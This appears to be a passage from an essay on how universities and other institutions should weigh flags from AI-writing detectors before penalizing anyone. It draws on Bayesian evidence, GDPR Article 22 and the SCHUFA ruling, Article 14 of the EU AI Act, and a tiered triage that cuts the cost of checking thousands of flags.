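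The same procedure can support a penalty. Suppose the whole essay had appeared in the file in a single paste, which the lecturer considers ten times as likely if the student used a machine as if she did not. Suppose also that she had no other drafts and could not explain her own argument, which is three times as likely if she used a machine, even after accounting for the paste. Together, these findings multiply the odds by 30, raising even the most cautious of the four starting figures from 49% to about 97%. The case then goes to a panel that took no part in the inquiry, and the student can reply to the evidence before the panel decides.

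### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires some of these checks. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

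In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve each result. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the agency would fall outside the rule, and the bank might be unable to explain a score it hadn't calculated.

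The ruling was about credit, so it is unclear how far it applies to a university that buys a text detector. Its reasoning suggests that a lecturer's signature would not be enough if nearly every flag led to a penalty. A lecturer who really weighs the drafts and the student's account is in a much better position.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and remain aware of automation bias. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. The listed uses include detecting prohibited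 behaviour by students "during tests", which may or may not cover a detector for coursework.

Awareness is a modest requirement. The mammography experiment suggests that even experienced people follow wrong advice, and knowing about this tendency may not prevent it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This protects against one person's carelessness, but two people who compare the same blurred picture with the same photograph can make the same mistake, as the program and the witness did in Robert Williams's case.

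### When there are thousands of flags

The obvious objection is that, at Washington State's volume, a detector could produce thousands of flags in a term, and no university can make all these checks for each one.

Most flags don't need a full inquiry, though. Suppose a detector flags 545 of 10,000 essays, as in the earlier example, and a full inquiry takes five hours. Investigating every flag would take about 2,700 hours. The university could start with a five-minute look at each student's file history and earlier work, which takes about 45 hours. If that clears half of the students, half-hour conversations with the others take about 136 hours. If a fifth of those conversations leave serious doubts, about 55 cases go to a full inquiry, which takes roughly 275 hours. The total is around 456 hours, a sixth of the original figure.

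The amount of checking should also depend on what the institution intends to do. A spam filter that moves an email to a junk folder needs none of the last four checks, because the recipient can move it back. A hospital should send someone to a patient after a sepsis alert even if only one alert in eight is right, because checking on the patient takes minutes and a missed infection can kill. A lecturer who only wants to give students writing advice can act on a weak flag, as long as she doesn't present the advice as an accusation.

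NeurIPS made a similar division when it asked some authors for version histories, but it rejected other papers outright, normally without appeal. The organisers could argue that rejection does less harm than expulsion because an author can submit the paper elsewhere. That would justify a lighter process but not the absence of one, especially since a short appeal limited to authors with dated drafts would have taken the organisers little work.

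A university that can't afford even a brief inquiry before it imposes a penalty should stop penalizing students on the basis of flags and spend its money on supervised writing or oral assessment. When a university skips the inquiry, the students whom the detector wrongly flags are left to prove that they did their own work.
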